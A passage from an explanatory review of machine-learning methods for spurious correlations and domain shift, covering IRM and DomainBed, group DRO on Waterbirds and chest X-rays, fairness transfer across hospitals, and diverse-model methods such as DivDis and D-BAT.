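Sampling noise limits how large λ can be. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and changed the probabilities to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar changes for colour. Real samples differ by about this much. No informative predictor then satisfied the constraint exactly, and the strict version of the method returned zero for every input.

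The same thing seems to have happened in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a different invariance condition called MRI. On two versions of the coloured digits, IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty had a training and test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that gives both labels a 50% chance on every image. A different optimisation method lowered IRMv1's test loss to 0.47 on one version but left it at 0.69 on the other. With that method, MRI reached 0.29 and 0.64, close to an oracle's 0.24 and 0.58.

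### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to devise IRM, tested it on coloured digits as part of a larger comparison of methods for unseen domains. They built a testbed called DomainBed, with seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST
- Rotated MNIST, with digits at six angles
- PACS, which includes photographs, cartoons and sketches
- VLCS, which combines four photo collections
- Office-Home, with pictures of everyday objects in four styles
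- Terra Incognita, with wild animals photographed at different locations
- DomainNet, a large collection in several styles

They compared ERM with eight methods. One was IRM, and four others (DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD) are designed to match the distribution of internal features across domains. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, MLDG simulates the shift to a new domain during training, and group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

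For each dataset, the team hid one domain at a time and trained on the others. Every method got 20 random settings, and one of three rules selected the best:

1. *Training-domain validation* keeps the setting that scores best on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the target domain resembles them.
2. *Leave-one-domain-out* trains with each setting several times, each time without one of the training domains, and scores it on the missing domain. It then retrains the best setting on all the training domains.
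3. *Test-domain validation*, the oracle, keeps the setting that scores best on labelled images from the target domain.

They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which required 45,900 networks. These are the accuracies averaged over the seven datasets, in percent:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
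| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the rules. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers on four of the datasets, for example 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, plus more training data on Rotated MNIST. Earlier papers may therefore have shown gains over ERM partly because their ERM baselines were weak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that the same techniques might also improve rival methods.

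IRM's small lead under the oracle comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, its average is 69.0% and ERM's is 70.7%.

### Choosing settings without target data

The selection rules help explain why IRM clearly beat ERM on Colored MNIST only when target labels were used to choose the settings. A network that uses colour scores better on held-out images from the training environments, so training-domain validation tends to pick, from 20 settings, one whose penalty was too weak to work.

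Colored MNIST has too few domains for leave-one-domain-out validation to work with an invariance penalty, although the rule looks better suited to the purpose because it tests each setting on an unfamiliar domain. The dataset has only three domains, so when one is the target and another is left out, one remains for training, and the penalty needs at least two to compare. Under this rule, IRM reached 36.3% and ERM 34.2%, both worse than guessing. Across all the datasets, training-domain validation was the better of the two usable rules.

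Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Like training, choosing that rule requires an assumption about how the target domain relates to the training domains, and nobody can test it beforehand. Theory offers limited help. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* checked a standard theory of learning across domains against many ERM models on three datasets and found that it did not tightly explain which models did well in a new domain.

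### Disputes over the benchmarks

Defenders of invariance can reply that most of DomainBed does not test it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that the domain changes the relation between image and label only in Colored MNIST. In the other six datasets it changes how the images look, but a drawing of a dog is still labelled as a dog. They also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons.

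Before DomainBed existed, Arjovsky and colleagues predicted that ERM should do well when people label images by looking at them, because the relation between image and label is then usually stable. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. If they are right, DomainBed is good evidence that IRM doesn't improve ordinary image classifiers, but only weak evidence about whether IRM helps with the problem it was meant for.

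*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports this distinction with theory. It argues that methods like IRM suit datasets in which a simple shortcut changes strongly between environments, such as Colored MNIST, and that the subtle, complex shifts in DomainBed weaken the conditions these methods need. But in the paper's own tests on a variant of Colored MNIST, IRM had only a small advantage over ERM. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72.0% accuracy in the new domain and ERM reached 69.0%, with standard deviations above two points over five seeds. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%. Since ERM did so well, colour must have been much less misleading in this variant than in the original.

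The choice of domains can also affect results on Colored MNIST. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the usual three. When colour had its usual correlation with the label in the new domain, accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the median. When that correlation was reversed, the gap nearly closed for the baseline methods. With two reversed domains, training always includes at least one of them, which makes colour a much less useful predictor even without a special penalty.

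Yu and colleagues identified a further weakness in the photographic datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet may already have covered the unseen domain. This affects both ERM and the methods compared with it, but it could hide a real difference between them. It can't explain the results on Colored MNIST, where DomainBed used a small network that wasn't pretrained.

Outside DomainBed, the results are mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2021 case study in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) where IRM gained little over ERM. It adds that IRM's performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the shortcut is. In *RMBRec* (2026), which treats different kinds of user behaviour as environments for a recommender system, all three invariance penalties tested clearly improved on the same model without one. The paper credits the penalties with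 suppressing noise specific to one behaviour, a milder problem than a reversed correlation.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares methods that can also use a few unlabelled images from the target domain. On three datasets with shortcuts, including Colored MNIST, most established methods transferred poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's method improved on ERM by 6.6% on Colored MNIST and by much more on the other two. Unlabelled target images further specify the task, so these gains don't show what training environments can achieve alone.

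*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance on broader grounds. Its example is a language model trained on text that repeatedly says Berlin is the capital of France. Frequency would favour this false statement, but the true one is invariant across sources of information. Applied to IRM, the argument is that a relation that holds in every environment probably reflects how the data were generated. This is a good reason to look for invariant predictors, but the results of Rosenfeld and Kamath concern a different question, whether a given penalty finds them.

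The argument also depends on which environments the developer has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a shortcut can look invariant if it doesn't vary across the training environments. If two hospitals use the same kind of scanner, the scanner's mark predicts the disease equally well in both, and IRM doesn't penalise a model for relying on it. Someone who knows about the scanners has to add data from a hospital that uses a different one.

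## Training for the worst-performing group on bird photographs and chest X-rays

Invariance penalties need data from several sources between which the shortcut varies. A single source can also expose a shortcut if it contains a few examples in which the shortcut fails. If a few sick patients at the original hospital had no scanner mark, a model that relied on the mark would misdiagnose them, but its average score would hardly change. A developer who scored those patients separately would notice the errors at once.

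*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, builds this separate score into the training objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied it in large neural networks. The developer divides the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of a label and a suspect attribute. Training then minimises the average loss in the worst group:

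minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the sum runs over the examples in group g

Here θ is the network's weights and n_g is the number of examples in group g. Under ERM, a group with 1% of the examples supplies only 1% of the terms in the average loss. Group DRO trains the model for any mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture consists entirely of the hardest group. The model doesn't take the group as an input, so it can be used on new cases without group labels.

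The worst group can change from one training step to the next, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and update it as training goes on:

1. Pick a group at random, then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, with a step in proportion to q_g.

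With four groups at 0.25 each, η = 0.1 and a loss of 2, the chosen group's weight rises to about 0.29. Groups whose loss stays high therefore come to dominate training. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### The Waterbirds dataset

To test the method, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task in the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

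| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly and get every waterbird on land wrong. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in the small groups.

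The team also used two larger datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and a model may wrongly rely on gender to do so. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

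### Two objectives with the same solutions

Group DRO can become useless when a large network memorises the exceptions in its training data. Suppose the scanner mark matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients, who form one group, and the other 5% form the second group. The disease sign matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients in each group. The table gives the errors of four rules a network might learn.

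| Rule | Average training error | Worst-group training error | Average error, new patients | Worst-group error, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Follow the disease sign | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Follow the mark and memorise the exceptions | 0 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| Follow the disease sign and memorise the exceptions | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

A network large enough to memorise patients can learn either of the last two rules. Both have zero training error in each group, so neither ERM nor group DRO favours one over the other. If the network can't memorise patients, only the first two rules remain. ERM then produces the rule that uses the mark, which has the lower average error, while group DRO produces the rule that uses the disease sign, which has the lower worst-group error.

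Sagawa and colleagues found much the same in practice. Under standard training, networks trained with either objective classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. To prevent this, the team used two forms of regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. One was a penalty on large weights, set to 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the images, instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, and after three passes through the sentences instead of 20.

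These are the accuracies in the worst group of the test set, in percent:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

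CelebA is the clearest case. Under standard training, group DRO reached 100% accuracy in every group of the training set but only 41.1% in the worst group of the test set. This is a failure of compliance, because the network met group DRO's requirement only on images it had memorised. With a strong weight penalty, accuracy in the worst group fell to 93.4% on the training set but rose to 86.7% on the test set.

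Regularisation without group DRO made the image classifiers worse. When a network can't fit all its training data, ERM favours errors in small groups because they add the least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM model classified only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and raising the weight penalty did not.

Sagawa and colleagues say the two objectives perform similarly under standard training, but group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds. Both networks fitted every training image, so they must have scored about the same on either objective. The choice of objective presumably changed the path training took, and so which of the perfectly fitting networks it reached, much as the starting weights did in the two-weight example.

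Even with regularisation, small groups had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

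In a wider search over settings, group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points below ERM's on the three datasets. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it corresponds to ordinary held-out performance. Waterbirds is a mild case of structural conflict because the background helps identify most birds, and a model that stops using it loses some average accuracy, as in the table of four rules.

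### Balancing the groups

A simpler way to stop the background from predicting the bird is to even out the group sizes. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways of doing this. Reweighting draws examples from each group equally often, so the network sees the same few waterbirds on land repeatedly. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds dataset.

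They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, trained five networks with each combination, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the suspect attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. The last column shows the average when they instead chose settings by overall validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

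| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO leads on average only because of its results on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset, because the negation words appear in only a small share of the sentences and a network still has to learn much else from the data.

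Subsampling was also the only method that hardly needed regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong weight penalties, it lost 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting 12. Reweighting has the same weakness as group DRO, since a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight. Subsampling instead changes the data. In the 224 images it keeps, the background matches the bird only half the time, so a network that relied on the background would have to memorise half of the images, compared with 5% in the full set.

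Repeated runs agreed more closely under group DRO than under ERM on CelebA, but less closely on Waterbirds. The standard deviation over five runs on CelebA was 1.1 points for group DRO and 3.7 for ERM, while on Waterbirds it was 3.4 for group DRO and 1.0 for ERM.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined whether networks that rely on the background also learn to recognise birds. They trained networks with ERM on Waterbirds-like data and tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. When the training data contained no birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Networks trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the ordinary networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

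The last layer of such a network is a linear model, like the one with two weights. The earlier layers already compute signals for the bird and for the background, and the last layer gives too much weight to the background. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) therefore keeps the earlier layers and replaces only the last one:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Take a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group.
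3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced examples from the validation set. The figures are again worst-group accuracies, and the group DRO figures are published results.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 91.4 |
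| CelebA | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the datasets, although it changed only the last layer. It also reduced the spread between runs on the two image datasets, but not on the two text datasets. Average accuracy fell by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.0 on CelebA, similar to or more than the drop with group DRO.

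The method works only if the earlier layers have learned the right signal. Because ImageNet weights may have supplied that signal on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the signal from the bottom half if that half showed a digit or an item of clothing. Recovery was much less successful for cars and trucks, unless the digit didn't match the label in some training images.

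### Group labels for choosing the model

ERM results for Waterbirds vary widely between studies. With the same type of pre-trained network, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' wider search, 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' table, and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. Group DRO's improvement over ERM was therefore nearly 28 points in Sagawa and colleagues' study but only 1.6 points in Idrissi and colleagues', a difference well within the variation between runs.

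In the last column of Idrissi and colleagues' table, ERM averaged 73.5% when only the validation set had group labels, while group DRO averaged 65.6% when only the training set had them. Group labels thus helped more in choosing among ordinary networks than in training with a special objective. Similarly, in DomainBed, the rule for choosing settings could decide whether a method beat ERM. DFR also trains on the labelled validation examples. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such examples should use them to improve the model, not only to tune it.

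The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, an ordinary random split would keep the imbalance. A random split of the same proportions would put only about 14 images of waterbirds on land in the validation set, so a single mistake would change the measured accuracy for that group by seven percentage points.

Someone still has to know which attribute to label, though a rough guess can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a label for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, below the 86.7% it reached with the correct attribute but far above ERM's 37.8%.

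Recent work has not removed the need for group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still classifies the methods it compares by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), group DRO used group labels in both training and validation and reached 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, about the same as in 2019. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a method related to group DRO that focuses on the highest-loss examples and needs no group information. This method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

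Group labels also don't capture changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. Group DRO did better than on the original data, but the paper attributes this to the dataset mislabeling three landbird species as waterbirds.

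### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

All these tests use the same kinds of photographs in training and testing and change only the proportions of the groups. A new hospital may also have different scanners, patients and diagnostic habits. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined what happens at new hospitals to models that treat groups of patients equally at the hospital where they were trained.

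Researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient groupings (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three seeds. The methods included ERM, group DRO and DANN, which here matches a network's internal features across patient groups instead of domains. The *fairness gap* was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the network missed.

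ERM left large gaps between groups, such as a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40 for an enlarged heart. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap in Boston with about the same overall AUC on held-out data. But in recognising X-rays with no disease, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The correlation was −0.85 for age.

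The team then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung by sex and race. It was weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five. In the negative cases, a developer who chose the fairest model in Boston would tend to get a less fair one elsewhere.

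The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), gives an example in the other direction, from California to Boston. In California, an ERM model missed illness about equally often in women and men. In Boston, its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Equalising the California error rates more exactly could not have prevented this gap, because they were already about equal.

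Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data. They first discarded models whose AUC was too far below that of the best ERM model. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's fairness gap at other hospitals exceeded that of the fairest model, which an oracle chose using data from those hospitals. They averaged this excess over 42 combinations of hospital dataset, task and patient grouping.

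Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. The measure of this information was how well a logistic regression could predict the group from the features. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average excess over the oracle. A plausible explanation is that a model can have equal error rates in Boston because several effects of age or race happen to cancel out, and they no longer do at a new hospital. This is less of a problem for a model that carries little information about the group.

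This evidence is useful because the selection rule needs no target labels, but it is less conclusive than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 results for each rule could not give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁵, so the test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the data as separate observations. The 42 results also overlap because they come from the same models and five external datasets. A logistic regression may miss some information about the group, as with gender in language models.

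Requiring a model to remove information about the group can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that sex directly causes differences in the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, and that a model for those diseases should use sex to the extent that it matters.

### When several things change at once

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues at Google, including D'Amour and Heller, worked out when a model that is fair at one hospital should stay fair at another. Their 2022 paper, *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, separates three kinds of change between hospitals: in the patients' demographics, in how common each disease is within a demographic group, and in what the data look like for patients with the same demographics and disease.

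Whether a model's fairness transfers to a new hospital depends on what differs there and on how fairness is defined. *Equalised odds* requires a model to have the same error rates in each group among patients with the same true diagnosis. A gap in equalised odds stays the same if patients of the same group and diagnosis produce the same distribution of inputs at both hospitals. In that case, having more elderly patients or a higher rate of disease would not change the gap, but a new camera might change the inputs and therefore the gap. *Demographic parity* requires the same average prediction in every group. A higher rate of disease in one group can break it even if the camera stays the same, because the inputs from that group change.

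The first case is a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The team trained it on cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. At the US sites, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points, which most people would have considered fair. In Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

Statistical tests found all three kinds of change, and none of the requirements under which fairness should transfer were met. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three medical conditions differed in frequency even after the team adjusted for age and sex. The images also differed among comparable patients. For one common type of growth in women over 65, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US.

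In their second case, the team tested a fairness requirement in a different setting from the one where they had imposed it. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from general units to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They then adjusted its predictions to give equalised odds across age groups, and tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
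|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in equalised odds | about 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gap in accuracy between age groups | 7% | 0.8% | about 7% | 11.4% |

The adjustment worked almost perfectly in the general units but made the model less fair in the cardiac units. This may be because, before the adjustment, patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than other age groups in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units. A correction that adds five points for a group that is five points behind removes the gap, but the same correction doubles the gap where that group is already five points ahead.

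Schrouff and colleagues conclude that a fairness correction made at the original site is guaranteed to transfer mainly in cases where only the demographics change. They recommend collecting some data from the intended site early so that developers can test what has changed before choosing a remedy. They also recommend monitoring fairness after deployment.

### Checking a model on site

A model's threshold, the score above which it reports a disease, is worth checking at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), an X-ray classifier kept most of its ability to rank patients when it was moved from a Maryland hospital to a Californian one, with AUC falling from 0.857 to 0.824. With the old thresholds, however, it detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4%.

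Error rates for each group depend on the same thresholds, so this kind of failure can also make the results of a fairness test misleading. A model that misses nearly every case in every group has almost no fairness gap. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so their results may not apply to a hospital that kept its old thresholds.

A hospital may be able to measure a fairness gap with few labelled images. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists with 64,740 unlabelled ones to compare a model's errors in women and men. The unlabelled images reduced the variance of the estimated gap in detection rates by 60.9%. Achieving the same variance with labelled images alone would take about 1,280 of them.

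Such checks are still uncommon in at least some fields. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify fetal ultrasound images. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that had not contributed training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. None tested a remedy for such gaps prospectively.

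## Training several different models and choosing among them

Group DRO and balancing both need some training examples in which the shortcut fails. If every sick patient in the records has the scanner mark and no healthy patient does, there is no small group to give more weight to. Several research teams therefore train a set of different members of F* instead of looking for the right predictor in a single training run. They then choose one using a little extra information, usually a few labels from the target domain.

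Changing the random seed rarely produces enough variety, because networks tend to learn whichever signal is easiest. Ross and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid this by training models in succession, penalising each for using the pixels that earlier ones relied on. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues trained whole sets of models with a penalty on similar input gradients in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021). They also argued that no method can generalise to a new domain from independent examples of the old one alone, so some further information is needed.

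### Four rules that fit the same records

Suppose that the disease sign and the scanner mark are each either present or absent. In training, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. At the target hospital, half of the patients are sick and the sign still matches the diagnosis, but the mark appears at random on half of the images. Training settles what to predict when the two signals agree. It leaves open what to predict when they disagree, so four rules fit the records perfectly:

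| Rule | Sign but no mark | Mark but no sign | Target patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | sick | healthy | 100% |
| Follow the mark | healthy | sick | 50% |
| Sick if either is present | sick | sick | 75% |
| Sick only if both are present | healthy | healthy | 75% |

A developer who has trained the sign rule and the mark rule needs very few labels to choose between them. The rules disagree on half of the target patients, and the true diagnosis of any one of those patients shows which rule is right. One label is therefore enough if the developer picks a patient on whom the rules disagree, and five patients picked at random will include at least one such patient 97% of the time. The developer needs slightly more labels if some are wrong. With 10% of diagnoses wrong, relying on a single label leads to the wrong choice 10% of the time, but going with the majority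 of three does so only about 3% of the time.

Now suppose the developer has the other three rules but not the sign rule. Any two of them disagree on at least half of the patients whose signals conflict, so the set looks diverse. The developer labels one patient with the sign but no mark, who turns out to be sick, and keeps the "either" rule because it is the only one that fits this label. That rule misdiagnoses every patient with the mark but no sign, a quarter of the total. Also labelling one of those patients would show that all three candidates are wrong, but the developer still could not get the sign rule by choosing among them.

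### Heads that must disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis. It trains one network with a shared body and several *heads*, final layers that each make their own predictions. Besides the labelled training data, it needs unlabelled data from the target domain. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

- L(fᵢ) is the ordinary classification loss of head i on the labelled data, which keeps every head in F*.
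- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. It is zero when one head's prediction gives no clue to the other's.
- R(fᵢ) measures how far a head's overall mix of predictions on the unlabelled data departs from an assumed mix of labels, usually that of the training data. It stops a head from giving every target image the same label.

Lee and colleagues use mutual information because a head rewarded only for disagreeing could predict the exact opposite of another head on every target image while still relying on the same signal. Exact opposites have high mutual information, so DivDis penalises them. In the example, the sign rule and the mark rule are the only pair of the four rules with zero mutual information at the target hospital, so DivDis would favour that pair, which is the one the developer wants.

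To choose a head, the developer can label the target images on which the heads disagree most, or label a random sample of target images. The developer can also choose without target labels by looking at saliency maps on the training images and keeping the head that uses the right part of the image, but this requires knowing which part is right.

For the main test, Lee and colleagues removed every bird on the wrong background from the training photographs. Group DRO then had no such birds to learn from, and its accuracy in the worst group was 47.1%, which is worse than guessing. DivDis, which trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose between them, reached 82.4%. Choosing in the same way between two ordinary networks trained with different seeds gave only 36.0%, so the labels were of little use unless training had produced a good candidate.

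On this dataset and a similar one built from celebrity photographs, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two other methods that used 128. One added the labelled target images to the training set, and the other used them to refit the last layer, as in deep feature reweighting. However, DivDis also used unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not have.

DivDis achieved a much smaller gain on a naturally occurring shortcut. In a public collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which a network can detect instead of the disease. DivDis raised AUC on patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. Even for this gain, Lee and colleagues had to choose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the shortcut and identifying which X-rays contained it.

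### How many labels a choice needs

Lee and colleagues also prove how many randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of N heads. If the best head's error rate is lower than the runner-up's by Δ, then

m = 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ²

labels suffice to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. For the sign rule and the mark rule, Δ is 0.5, and the formula gives 36 labels for 95% confidence. Five were enough in the example because the labels contained no errors and one of the rules was perfect, whereas the formula has to cover less convenient cases.

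The number of labels needed depends much more on the gap between the heads' error rates than on the number of heads. By the formula, 20 heads with the same gap would need only 54 labels, while two heads whose error rates differ by 10 percentage points would need 877. A developer may not need that many, because picking the wrong one of two similar heads raises the error rate only slightly. On pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, the team found that one label was enough if they chose the image by how much the heads disagreed on it, and 32 were enough if they chose images at random.

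### Training the second model against the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another, in a method they call D-BAT. The first model is an ordinary ERM model. The second minimises its loss on the training data plus α times its agreement with the first on unlabelled data. For an input with two possible classes, 0 and 1, the agreement is

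A = −log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predicted probabilities. If both models give the same class a probability of 0.9, A is 1.71. If they give 0.9 to opposite classes, it falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works when two features match the label perfectly in training and the unlabelled data contain other combinations of them. If the first model uses only one feature, the second will use only the other. In the hospital example, if the first model uses the mark, the second will use the sign. But the proof assumes that the first model relies on a single feature. If ordinary training produced the "either" rule, the second model would learn the "both" rule, which contradicts it whenever the signals conflict. The developer would then have two candidates that are each wrong for a quarter of patients.

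The table shows the percentage accuracy of the better of two models for each source of unlabelled data. In the Camelyon17 dataset, a network has to detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled target data | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits joined to clothes | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
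| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

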